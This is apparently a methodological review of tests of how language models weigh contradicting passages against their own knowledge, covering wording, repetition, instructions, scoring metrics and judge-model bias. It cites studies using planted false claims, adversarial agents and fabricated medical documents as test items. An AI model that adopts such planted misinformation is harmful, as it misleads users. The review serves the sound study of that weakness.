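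Repetition looks like the simplest scale, because a tester only has to count copies. But the effect need not grow in proportion to the count. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), language model agents scheduled a meeting through shared message boards while adversarial agents falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the question again with the whole conversation in the prompt. They got the false answer 58% of the time. Removing the single most important message only reduced this to 50%, while removing the set of repeated claims reduced it to 2%. If one copy is enough to persuade a model, the difference between four copies and five will be tiny. (A participant's travel plans aren't something a model learns in training, so this result concerns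 repetition in general and not a conflict with a parametric belief.)

Testers also need to distinguish repetition from agreement between sources. Five independent news reports are better evidence than one, but five copies of the same report are not. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) separated the two in a synthetic setting and found that repetition alone could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source. Instructions in the prompt did not sufficiently fix this. The number of passages may also explain some disagreements between older studies. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which models gave a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time when they had 50 to 100 passages to read, far below the rates that Longpre and colleagues found with a single passage.

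### How much of the passage is false

A tester can also start with a passage that supports the held answer and contradict its sentences one by one. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, did this with the supporting texts for science questions. On 200 questions, GPT-4o was right 73% of the time with no text and 91.5% with the original text. Adding one contradictory sentence for every two in the original barely changed accuracy (90.5%), but replacing every sentence with a contradictory one reduced it to 67.5%.

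When Kim and colleagues replaced the sentences gradually, performance declined slowly and then dropped sharply once no original sentence was left. This makes sense if the remaining original sentences still indicate the answer. Suppose two sentences in a four-sentence passage name the right gas. A tester who contradicts the other two makes half the passage false but removes no support for the answer the model already believes. Counting only the sentences that bear on the answer, and recording how many support each side, would be more informative.

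If only some of the relevant sentences support the counter-answer, the passage also contradicts itself. A model that keeps its belief after reading such a passage may be relying on the passage's true sentences rather than on its memory. The conflict is purely between passage and belief only when every relevant sentence supports the counter-answer.

### Wording

The same false claim can be worded as a flat assertion, a rumour or an order. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, worded 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested 16 open models on facts that each model had answered correctly beforehand. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most effective, along with formal language, appeals to authority and the tone adults use with small children. Models followed the claim less often when it was attributed to somebody's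 brother, phrased as a question or hedged with "might".

Some of these wordings don't assert the claim. Someone could accept "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" and still believe that the capital is Paris, so a model that answers "Paris" hasn't resisted the claim. With "Suppose London is the capital of France", a model that answers "London" may just be following the instruction. Both wordings fail the test for strict incompatibility, and a tester should leave them off the scale. The remaining wordings can be ordered from less to more persuasive, but this order is an average over models, and individual models vary. In some model families, the differences between kinds of wording grew with model size, so the same change of wording can have a small effect on one model and a large one on another.

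In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attributed a wrong answer to a source and stated what percentage of previous questions the source had got right. The four models they tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, adopted the wrong answer more often as the percentage rose. This method varies the wording by changing a single number, so the prompt's length, style and detail stay the same.

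A stated accuracy also gives the tester a standard for when the model ought to switch. Suppose the model's own answer *h* is right with probability *c*, and the source is right with probability *s*. Suppose also that their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If the source names a different answer *k*, the odds that *k* is right and not *h* are

*s*(1 − *c*) : *c*(1 − *s*)

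These odds favour *k* exactly when *s* is greater than *c*. So a model that is right on 90% of such questions should keep its answer against a source that is right 80% of the time, and give it up against one that is right 95% of the time. None of the other scales has a point at which a sensible reader should switch answers.

### Document format

Luo and colleagues had a model write up each false claim as three kinds of document. The casual version is a three-sentence LinkedIn-style post with an invented author and a reaction count. The medium version is an encyclopedia-style article with at least five citations, and the formal version is a professional paper with at least eight references.

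In one item, a man with a stab wound to the chest needs the fluid around his heart drained, but the documents recommend draining the space around his lung. The post is 120 words long, while the article is 581 and uses the extra length to explain away the patient's normal breath sounds and central windpipe, which count against its diagnosis. Changing the format therefore also changes the length, explanation and citations.

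Format made a clear difference mainly for Claude Sonnet 5, which carried out the user's request less often as the documents became more formal and detailed. The other four models mostly did what the user asked in every format. Luo and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 5's results changed because the longer documents contained more fabricated detail, not because it trusts authoritative documents less. With all the models, more formal and detailed documents also made it harder to tell which parts of a response came from the document. To isolate the effect of format, a tester could present the same 120 words once as a post and once as an extract from a clinical guideline.

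Luo and colleagues also varied the stakes. With the chest-wound document, the user wants to expand either personal study notes or an emergency department's protocol. The stakes can affect the results even though the document, and therefore the degree of conflict, stays the same. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 carried out fewer of the high-stakes requests, while the other three models showed little or no difference. The models flagged the false claim about equally often at both levels. A tester who wants to compare degrees of conflict should keep the request fixed.

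### Who should rate plausibility

Luo and colleagues also had their five models rate the medium-format documents from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (already true), then rounded each document's average rating to a whole number. As rated plausibility rose, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The share that carried out the request rose from about 80% to nearly all, and Sonnet 5 accounted for almost all of that increase.

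This pattern is worrying because the errors that models flag least are also the ones a user is least likely to notice. But the models under test were also the raters. Every document they rated was false, and each model had shown beforehand that it could usually give the right answer, so a rating of 3 means that the raters missed the error. It would be surprising if models often flagged errors that they had just missed as raters. The two measurements do differ somewhat, since Luo and colleagues saw cases in which a model rated a document as fully plausible and then objected when asked to use it. Still, some of the relationship probably arises because the same models did both tasks.

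Leaving out the target model's own rating would help a little, though models trained on similar text are likely to miss similar errors. The rounded average also hides disagreement. If two models rate a document 0 and three rate it 3, the rounded average is 2, a rating none of them gave.

People aren't an obvious replacement for model raters, because few could judge the chest-wound document and experts are expensive. There is some evidence, however, that people use plausibility more reliably than models do on everyday matters. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) used ambiguous Turkish sentences in which a clause could describe either of two nouns. Making one reading more plausible shifted native speakers' choices by 38.9 percentage points. Three language models were much less sensitive to the change, and one shifted in the wrong direction. The experiment tested how models interpret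 sentences, not how they rate claims, so it is only indirect evidence about model raters.

The right rater depends on what the scale is for. A tester needs ratings from people like the user to find out which errors both a model and its user would miss, and ratings from experts to find out how far a claim is from established knowledge. The most direct measure of conflict with one model's belief may be how low a probability that model assigns to the counter-answer closed-book, which requires no rater. Shapira and colleagues used a version of this to choose their wrong answers, picking the wrong option that Llama-3.3-70B scored highest. The target model's own probabilities would fit a belief test better, although they have the problems with spelling and length described earlier.

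### Whether the steps are even

Labels such as "low" and "high", or 1 to 5, only rank passages. If a model adopts 80% of the claims rated 4, 70% of those rated 3 and 20% of those rated 2, it may have a threshold between 2 and 3, or the raters may have used 2 for a much wider range of claims.

Comparisons can help to settle this. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) draws on human judgments of both kinds, one set in which people rated how likely each event was and another in which they had to rank 12 sentences. A ranking by itself still gives only an order. But if many people compare the same pairs, the amount of disagreement shows how far apart two claims are. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for this, each claim *i* has a score *sᵢ*, and the probability that a rater finds *i* more plausible than *j* is

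1 / (1 + e^−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*))

Suppose 73% of raters find the documented rival answer more plausible than a mild edit, and 95% find the mild edit more plausible than an absurd one. In log-odds, the first gap is then about 1.0 and the second about 2.9. Labelling the three claims 3, 2 and 1 would treat these gaps as equal, though the second is nearly three times as large as the first.

Well-spaced ratings may still not correspond to equal steps inside the model. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared prompts with no conflict, with one false sentence, and with a coherent false paragraph. They switched off parts of the small model Gemma-2b one at a time and measured how its answers about capital cities changed. Switching off almost any part made the remembered answer less likely when there was no conflict, but more likely after the false paragraph.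 Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because the remembered answer had a probability of only 0.03 after the false paragraph and could hardly fall further.

Switching off one attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another, made the passage's answer more likely by 0.13 when the prompt had one false sentence, but less likely by 0.17 when it had the paragraph. So the paragraph doesn't seem to simply strengthen the sentence's effect, and a straight line fitted through the three conditions could be misleading. It's safer to report each condition separately, and to add intermediate passages wherever the model's behaviour changes abruptly.

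## Turning passages into scored test items

As the Kodimunai example showed, the correct response to a contradicting passage depends on the instruction. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the document in the prompt repeats the myth that it does. A model that answers "yes" has followed the document but is factually wrong. If it answers "no", it may have noticed the conflict and relied on its own knowledge, or it may have ignored the document. Without an instruction on how to treat the document, the tester can't mark either answer right or wrong.

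### Five tasks from the same passages

In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues pair the same questions and passages with five different instructions. The table gives the correct answers for a model that believes fishing is the main occupation in Kodimunai.

| Task | Instruction | Passages in the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from the passage | Extract the full sentence that answers the question | IT | The sentence about IT, medicine and other fields |
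| Answer from the passage | Use only the passage, with no outside knowledge | IT | IT |
| Answer from own knowledge | Ignore everything supplied and give your own belief | IT | Fishing |
| Combine both | Use your own knowledge along with the passage, which may be unreliable | IT | Fishing and IT |
| Answer from two passages | Reflect both passages, even if they contradict each other | Fishing and IT | Fishing and IT |

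All the tasks except copying are multiple choice, with four options. The prompts allow the model to choose more than one.

The answer key is easier to defend for the first three tasks than for "combine both", where the prompt asks for the model's best answer and warns that the source isn't always reliable. A model that is confident about fishing could reasonably answer just "fishing", but the key treats this as half an answer. The problem is worse when the passage is implausible. For the grooves on Phobos, a model must list the witch's dance party as a possible cause to get full marks.

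### Results by task

Contradictions did not lower scores when the model only had to copy. Sun and colleagues score this task by F1, which combines the share of the model's words that belong to an acceptable sentence with the share of that sentence's words that the model reproduced. All five open models scored higher with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage, by 3 points (Qwen2.5-14B) to 20 points (OLMo2-7B). Sun and colleagues suggest that text at odds with the real world is less ambiguous to copy from. The editor model had also removed explanations from these passages, which may have raised scores by leaving fewer wrong sentences to pick.

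When the model had to use knowledge from either source, contradictions lowered its score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each kind of passage.

| Model | From the passage: agreeing | Plausible | Implausible | From own knowledge: agreeing | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
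| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

On the own-knowledge task, all five models did best with an agreeing passage and worst with a plausible contradiction. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with implausible contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones. It could usually pick out its own answer when the passage supported it, so trouble with the question or the format probably doesn't explain most of the 55.5-point drop between agreeing passages and plausible contradictions.

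Results on the passage-only task are less uniform. Implausible contradictions lowered scores more than plausible ones for three of the open models and less for the other two. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. Sun and colleagues call this the largest such gap of any model, but their results include gaps of 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 36 for Qwen2.5-7B.

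With implausible passages, Qwen2.5-14B gave the passage's answer only 41.6% of the time when instructed to use the passage, and its own answer only 48.4% of the time when instructed to use its own knowledge. Calling it either stubborn or gullible would therefore be misleading. A test with just one of these instructions would have revealed only one of the two faults.

### When the key requires two answers

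On the two-passage task with a plausible contradiction, the six models scored between 41.2% (Mistral-7B) and 60.9% (OLMo2-13B), with GPT-5.2 at 59.7%. These look like moderate successes, but the score is F1 again, and a model can do fairly well on it without ever giving the complete answer. Suppose the correct answer is "fishing and IT" and the model chooses only fishing. Everything it chose is correct, so its precision is 1. It found one of the two answers, so its recall is 0.5, and

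F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 66.7%

A model that always picks just one correct answer therefore scores 66.7%, although it never reports the disagreement. The models seem to have done roughly this. Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and both OLMo models chose exactly the right pair on only 0.2% to 1.3% of questions. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6% with implausible contradictions, which is consistent with naming one correct answer every time, though other mixtures of answers could produce the same score.

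The comparison with agreeing passages is also unfair, because one answer is enough when the passages agree. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 79.5% exactly correct when the passages agreed to 1.3% when they disagreed. A model that only ever chooses one letter per question would show a similar drop even if the second answer didn't conflict with anything it believed. A better control would be a question with two compatible answers, such as two languages spoken in one country, with a passage for each.

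The same problem may affect the later study *Accurate but Not Humble*, in which Sun and colleagues test agents, models that can search and run code over many steps. GPT-5 was correct on 3.2% of questions with two conflicting passages, compared with 58.4% of controls with two consistent passages. The grading prompt accepts an answer only if it covers every reference answer. If the conflict questions have two reference answers and the controls have one, part of the 55-point gap comes from requiring both answers.

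### How firmly to word the instruction

A model may fail the own-knowledge task because the instruction isn't forceful enough. To check this, Sun and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B with three wordings, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". The strongest wording didn't reliably help. Mistral's average score rose slightly, from 46.5% to 49.5%, while OLMo's fell from 44.5% to 30.8%.

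Sun and colleagues report that the wording changed the absolute scores but not the ordering of the conditions. Mistral's detailed results support this for the own-knowledge task, where its scores were always highest with agreeing passages and lowest with plausible contradictions, which lowered them by 29 to 32 points. On the passage-only task, however, the same results contradict the main experiment. With the neutral wording, Mistral scored 44.8% with an agreeing passage and 57.5% with a plausible contradiction, so the contradiction seems to have helped. In the main experiment, the scores were 65.3% and 28.5%. Mistral also scored higher with the contradiction under the other two wordings. Until someone explains the discrepancy, Mistral's passage-only results are weak evidence for any conclusion.

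Wu and colleagues also compared three prompt wordings for *ClashEval*, using GPT-4. The strict prompt told the model to adhere to the document, while the loose one told it to use reasonable judgement. With the loose prompt, the model adopted the document's answer less often, and its adoption rate fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose. Chen and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Flash to use the supplied text but override it where it conflicted with established facts. This instruction changes the correct response to the true answer, whichever source it comes from. On deliberately corrupted texts, it raised average accuracy from 63.0% to 73.5%.

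### One passage or two

Instructions may also explain why published results on these tests disagree so much. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* argues that researchers have compared three different situations as if they were one. When the model receives a single document, its response depends mainly on the document's quality. When its own answer competes with the document, its response depends most on how well it learned the fact. When the instruction specifies a source, the instruction matters more than either.

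There is strong evidence that instructions affect whether a model adopts a document's answer. The study gave five models 100 PopQA questions, each with a one-sentence document that supported a different answer from the reference. When the prompt said to use only the document, every model adopted the document's answer in all scored cases. When the prompt said to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rates were 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. GPT-5.5 resisted far better here than GPT-5.2 did in *Task Matters*. It is a newer model, but it also had a shorter text to ignore and an explicit warning.

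The case for a separate "competing" situation is weaker. On 450 questions, Claude adopted the document's answer 99.1% of the time when it saw only the document and the question. The rate fell to 85.1% when an earlier turn in the conversation contained Claude's own answer. GPT-5.5 fell similarly, from 98.4% to 84.0%. The study attributes this drop to the model's commitment to its earlier answer. But only the second prompt began with the words "New source disagrees", and those words alone might make a model more cautious. Adding them to the first prompt would show how much of the drop they cause.

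The framework also uses competition to explain why models seem to accept one passage but keep their own answers when they see two. It presents these results as a disagreement between two papers, but its reference for one paper carries the identifier of the other, by Xie and colleagues. Both results therefore seem to come from one experiment, which makes them easier to compare because the models and questions were the same in both conditions.

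*Three Regimes* never tests models with two passages, so Xie and colleagues' figures are the best check on its explanation. On PopQA, their eight models kept their original answer 1.7% to 15.8% of the time when both passages contradicted it. With one passage on each side, they kept it 43.0% to 65.4% of the time, an increase of 39 to 57 points depending on the model. In *Three Regimes*, an earlier commitment made four of the five models adopt the document's answer less often, by at most 14 points. The fifth, DeepSeek, adopted it 43 points less often, partly because it often gave neither answer. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models are years apart, but commitment looks too weak to explain most of Xie and colleagues' result.

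A simpler explanation is that the second passage is evidence for the held answer. A reader with no opinion would side with each of two equally good passages about half the time, and most of the models were not far from that. Xie and colleagues describe their results as strong confirmation bias, which fits GPT-4 but not ChatGPT. GPT-4 kept its answer 50.3% of the time when two passages contradicted it and only one supported it. ChatGPT chose the held answer 43.0% of the time with one passage on each side, and 30.0% when the contradicting side had two.

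The order of the passages can matter more than their balance. Llama2-7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. The 58.4% it scored in random order therefore mostly reflects a preference for the passage it read last, rather than for its own answer. The order made almost no difference for GPT-4. A two-passage item therefore needs to appear in both orders, with a separate score for each.

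### The memorization ratio

Once the instruction is fixed, the tester still needs a way to summarise the answers. The most common measure is the memorization ratio, which Longpre and colleagues introduced. If a model gives the held answer *n*ₕ times and the counter-answer *n*ₖ times, then

memorization ratio = *n*ₕ / (*n*ₕ + *n*ₖ)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions after reading contradicting passages. It gives 30 held answers, 50 counter-answers and 20 others, such as "uncertain" or a third name. Its ratio of held answers to held and counter-answers combined is 30 / 80, or 37.5%, which leaves out the 20 others. A model with 3 held answers, 5 counter-answers and 92 refusals would also score 37.5%.

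The memorization ratio excludes answers unrelated to either side, which can reverse a result. Xie and colleagues gave Llama2-7B one supporting and one contradicting passage, then added irrelevant ones. With one irrelevant passage, the model gave the held answer 63.5% of the time and the counter-answer 33.6%. With three, the figures fell to 58.9% and 27.8% because the model gave more unrelated answers. It kept its belief less often, but its memorization ratio rose from 65% to 68%.

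The ratio describes which source a model prefers when it chooses between them. It doesn't measure success, because a high value is good when the model is told to use its own knowledge and bad when it is told to use the passage. Reporting the three raw counts (held, counter and other) takes little extra space and lets readers calculate any ratio they want.

### Accuracy, prior bias and context bias

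*ClashEval* takes the truth as its standard. Wu and colleagues record whether the model's closed-book answer is right and whether the document is right, and define three measures:

- **Accuracy:** the probability that the model's final answer is right, given that the document or the closed-book answer is right.
- **Prior bias:** the probability that the final answer is wrong, given that the document is right and the closed-book answer is wrong.
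- **Context bias:** the probability that the final answer is wrong, given that the document is wrong and the closed-book answer is right.

The published bias figures need care, because the context bias that Wu and colleagues report for Claude Opus, 15.7%, matches neither definition of the term. When only its closed-book answer was right, Claude Opus kept that answer 58.5% of the time, adopted the document's answer 31.3% of the time and gave some other answer 10.2% of the time. By the definition above, its context bias is 31.3% + 10.2% = 41.5%, since both kinds of answer are wrong. Wu and colleagues also describe context bias as the probability of using the document's answer, which would make it 31.3%.

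Claude Opus's published context bias, 15.7%, is half of 31.3%, the rate at which it followed the document when only its own answer was right. All the other published bias figures are also half the corresponding rates, allowing for rounding. The rates were probably halved because the document-following errors were divided by the total for both groups of cases, instead of just the group in which they can occur. The two groups seem to have equal weight, since Claude Opus was right in 58.5% of cases when only its own answer was right and in 90.1% when only the document was, and the average of these is its published accuracy, 74.3%. Halving doesn't change the models' ranking, but it makes Claude Opus sound much more resistant than it was. The paper's headline finding that GPT-4o overrode its own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time uses the full rate, while GPT-4o's published context bias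 is 30.4%.

*ClashEval*'s standard prompt asks the model to answer the question using the retrieved text. A model that repeats a false figure from that text has arguably followed the prompt, but *ClashEval* counts the answer as a context bias error. For these measures, a prompt that explicitly asks for the true answer would be fairer.

### The difference from the agreeing passage

OLMo2-13B's results show why the agreeing passage is needed as a control. On the passage-only task, the model scored 16.0% with plausible contradictions and only 25.9% when the passage supported its own belief. The contradiction therefore accounts for at most about 10 points of its failure, which the first score alone would not show. For Mistral-7B, the difference is 37 points.

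For *n* questions, let *aᵢ* be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly with the agreeing passage and 0 if it doesn't, and let *bᵢ* be the same for the contradicting passage. The paired difference is

*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with agreeing passages and 50 with contradicting ones, so *D* is 30 points. It may have lost 30 questions and gained none, or lost 35 and gained 5. The gains are worth reporting, because a contradicting passage shouldn't often help a model, and many gains suggest that its answers are partly random. They also widen the margin of error. If *L* is the number of questions lost and *G* the number gained, the standard error of *D* is

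√(*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)²/*n*) / *n*

This gives a 95% margin of about ±9 points in the first case and ±11 in the second.

On the own-knowledge task, the difference *D* still combines two effects. An agreeing passage can help the model pick its own answer, and a contradicting passage can lead it to pick another. If a model scores 75% with no passage, 90% with an agreeing one and 50% with a contradicting one, *D* is 40 points, but the contradiction caused only 25 of them. Adding a no-passage condition separates the two effects.

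An irrelevant passage is a useful further control because any text in the prompt may affect the answer. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT a single irrelevant passage, it repeated the answer it already held in only 9.8% of cases and chose "uncertain" in 72.0%. Their setup treats abstention as correct here, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it shows how little a model may rely on its memory once the prompt contains a document.

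### Grading the answers

All of these measures require a person or program to decide which answer the model gave. Multiple choice makes this easy, but it also puts the answer the model already held in the prompt. After a passage about IT workers in Kodimunai, for example, the list of options includes "fishing", which may make the model more likely to return to that answer. Users rarely supply such a list, so the results may not carry over to ordinary questions.

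String matching is an easy but imprecise way to score free-text responses. The program in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* looks for the expected answer anywhere in the response and ignores words shorter than six letters, so it can miss short surnames. A simple search can also give credit for an answer that the response mentions but rejects.

The usual alternative is to have a judge model compare the response with a reference answer. The distinctions it has to make can be fine. In one example from the prompt that Sun and colleagues wrote for their judge, sources give the age of the oldest living person as 115 or 117. A response that gives only 117 is partially correct, one that says she is both 115 and 117 is incorrect, and one that attributes each age to a different source is correct.

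They compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two human annotators on 50 responses, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two graders agree on a share *p* of the items and would agree on a share *c* by chance, then

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each of them. If chance agreement were 50%, that gap would amount to only about three more disagreements out of 50. The kind of disagreement matters more than the number. In the toothache example, the reference answer was just "yes", you can treat one at home. GPT-4o wrote in its explanation that the response agreed with this, but still rejected it because of the harmful remedies.

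Errors like this don't cancel out. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions faithfully from the passage, whether the passage agrees with its belief or contradicts it. If the judge considers the faithful answers false only in the contradiction condition, and rejects a fifth of them there, the model will score 80% when the passage agrees with its belief and 64% when it contradicts it. The tester will then attribute to the target model a 16-point drop that the judge caused.

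In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this bias directly in 13 judge models. They replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one and asked the judge to grade two responses, one matching the new reference and one matching the old. The judge only had to compare each response with the reference it was given. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what a judge would get by rejecting everything. The most serious errors were rejections of responses that matched the wrong reference. When the replacement was the judge's own answer to the question, the drop almost disappeared, so the drop came from the conflict with the judge's knowledge, not from replacing the reference.

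A more direct prompt reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions only from 48.7 points to 34.1, and asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. The choice of judge mattered much more than the prompt. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any test. Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions, but the version with built-in reasoning lost 13.8.

These results count against a suggestion in *Task Matters* that stronger models may make more biased judges. Sun and colleagues based it partly on GPT-5.2's steep drop on the own-knowledge task, but that drop occurred because GPT-5.2 followed the passage when it should have ignored it. A biased judge makes the opposite mistake, using its own knowledge instead of the reference. GPT-5.2's 31-point drop on the passage-only task is more relevant, though choosing an answer from a passage is harder than checking whether two answers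 match.

### Hiding the question from the judge

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun and colleagues withhold the question from the judge, GPT-5, to try to keep it from answering the question itself. The judge is given only the response and the reference answers, so if both are "IT", for example, it has no claim to fact-check.

Hiding the question from the judge works best for short answers. A longer response often restates the question, as in "The most common occupation in Kodimunai is IT", and the judge can compare that claim with its prior knowledge. Hiding the question wouldn't have hidden the motor oil either. It can also make grading impossible. The response about toothache never contains the word "yes", so a judge that sees only the response and the reference "yes" can't determine whether they match.

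There is also little direct evidence that hiding the question from the judge helps. Sun and colleagues didn't compare grades with the question hidden and shown, and Lee and colleagues always showed it. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 agreed on whether answers were correct in 96% to 99% of cases, but three models with similar knowledge could make the same mistakes. Human annotators checked the judgements of whether the agent had noticed a conflict and whether its final answer admitted uncertainty, but not those of correctness. On whether the answer admitted uncertainty, the three models agreed with each other 88% to 93% of the time, but GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the annotators on only 72% of a sample of 50. Judge models therefore still need to be checked against people, even when they agree with each other.

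A tester can adapt Lee and colleagues' method to check a judge before using it. For some of the test's own questions, the tester writes one response that clearly matches the counter-answer and one that clearly matches the held answer. The judge then grades both responses twice, once with the counter-answer as the reference and once with the held answer. The tester already knows the correct grades, so any difference in accuracy between the two references measures the judge's bias on these questions.

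## Comparing models that received different tests

Sun and colleagues ended up with six very different tests from the same pool of about 13,670 questions. The table shows what happened to the questions.

| Model | Lost at the yes/no probe | Lost at validation | Kept | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 13,487 | 4 | 177 | 1.3% |
| OLMo2-13B | 13,207 | 4 | 456 | 3.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 10,752 | 22 | 2,893 | 21.2% |
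| Qwen2.5-14B | 9,379 | 38 | 4,250 | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7,432 | 18 | 6,217 | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | not reported | not reported | 7,250 | 53.0% |

Model size doesn't explain this order. OLMo2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B have roughly the same number of weights but kept 177, 2,893 and 6,217 questions respectively. The larger OLMo model kept more questions than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model kept about a third fewer than the smaller one.

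The probe itself probably accounts for much of the order, because a model that answers yes to nearly every candidate loses nearly every question, however many facts it can recall. Differences in knowledge don't explain the order. Larger models in a family usually recall more facts. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked for facts without a contradicting statement, the Qwen3 base models answered 28% correctly at 0.6 billion parameters and 64% at 14 billion. If Qwen2.5 follows the same pattern, its 14B version should have had more beliefs to test.

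Scores based on fewer questions are also less precise. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±7.4 percentage points with 177 questions and ±1.2 with 7,250. When told to ignore a plausible contradiction and give their own answer, OLMo2-7B scored 11.9% (95% interval roughly 7% to 17%) and GPT-5.2 scored 33.7% (32.6% to 34.8%).

These intervals describe how well each model would do on more questions like its own, but they don't show that the two models faced similar questions. The two largest sets total 13,467 questions, fewer than the pool contains, so any two of the six tests could in principle share no questions. In practice they must overlap a good deal, but the published counts don't show how much.

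### How different questions create a false difference

Suppose two models behave identically. Each follows a contradicting passage on 20% of well-known facts and 60% of obscure ones. The first model's test happens to be 80% well-known facts, and the second's only 30%. Their overall scores are

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%

The second model looks far more gullible only because its test has more obscure facts. With an even mix of obscure and well-known facts, both models would score 40%. Collecting more data wouldn't correct this. With 1,000 questions per model, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so it would be statistically significant.

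Something like this may have happened in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, by Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024). They kept only the questions that a model got wrong closed-book, then showed it a real document with the right answer, so a more knowledgeable model got a smaller test. On TriviaQA, Llama2-7B kept 33% of the questions, while Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, kept 15%. The table shows how often each model repeated its wrong answer after reading the document, with approximate counts calculated from the published rates.

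| Collection | Llama2-7B: questions | Repeated its wrong answer | Mixtral-8x7B: questions | Repeated its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2,555 | 3.4% (87) | 1,185 | 6.2% (73) |
| SearchQA | 4,775 | 2.2% (105) | 2,435 | 3.4% (83) |
| Natural Questions | 6,916 | 1.4% (97) | 4,996 | 1.7% (85) |

In all three collections, Mixtral repeated a wrong answer on fewer questions than the other model, but those questions made up a higher percentage of its test. This may be because both models have trouble with much the same questions, such as ambiguous ones, which make up a larger share of Mixtral's smaller tests. The counts aren't enough to confirm this, but anyone with the item-level results could check it quickly by comparing the models on the questions that both got wrong closed-book.

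### Testing only what every model knows

The most direct remedy is to give all the models the same questions, as Luo and colleagues did. They sampled 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, then used a language model to filter out eight for which no wrong option would make a credible passage relevant to a real decision. Of the remaining 142, they kept the 86 that all five models answered with at least 80% accuracy.

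Using the same questions for every model removes the problem of different mixes and makes comparisons more precise than the small number of questions suggests. Suppose one model follows the passage on 50 of 86 questions and another on 40. If the models had answered unrelated sets of questions, the difference of 11.6 points would have a margin of about ±15. But if they answered the same 86 questions and differed on only 18, with only the first following the passage on 14 and only the second on 4, the margin falls to about ±9. Asking each question several times doesn't add independent questions, so Luo and colleagues average the repeated answers to each question before they calculate the error.

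The drawback is that the set contains no false beliefs and few obscure facts. An item stays only if every model answers it correctly, so one model that is weak on a subject can remove most of that subject from the test for all models. The screened pool of 142 can still be reused, since only the accuracy filter depends on which models take part.

A tester could include some false beliefs by using only questions to which all the models hold the same answer, right or wrong. This would include shared misconceptions but exclude a mistake that only one model makes, such as the one about who produced *The Cardinal*. It also wouldn't help much when one model has a very small set of questions. Sun and colleagues' six models could have at most 177 questions in common, and they may hold opposite answers to some of those.

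### Reweighting by popularity or confidence

Another remedy keeps each model's own questions but changes how much they count. The tester sorts the questions into groups, finds the rate *rₖ* at which the model follows the passage in each group *k*, and combines the rates using the same weights *wₖ* for every model:

adjusted score = Σ *wₖrₖ*

If well-known and obscure facts each get a weight of one half, both models in the earlier example score 40%. This makes the scores somewhat less precise, because a few questions may have to represent a whole group. If the first model's set has 177 questions, about 35 cover obscure facts, and these now count for half the score. The margin of error grows from about ±6.6 points to ±8.8. If a model's set has no obscure facts, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

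The weights have to be calculated separately for each model, from the questions in its own set. If ten questions about villages each have a weight of one tenth and a model keeps only two of them, villages will count for a fifth of what the tester intended. Lin and Lin (2026) had the same problem in *Balance of Benchmarks*, which combined scores from 148 published benchmarks, although developers had reported only about 10% of the possible results. They wanted similar benchmarks to share their influence as a group, but fixed weights gave a group too little influence on a model's score when only some of its benchmarks had been reported. They therefore calculated each model's weights from the benchmarks reported for it.

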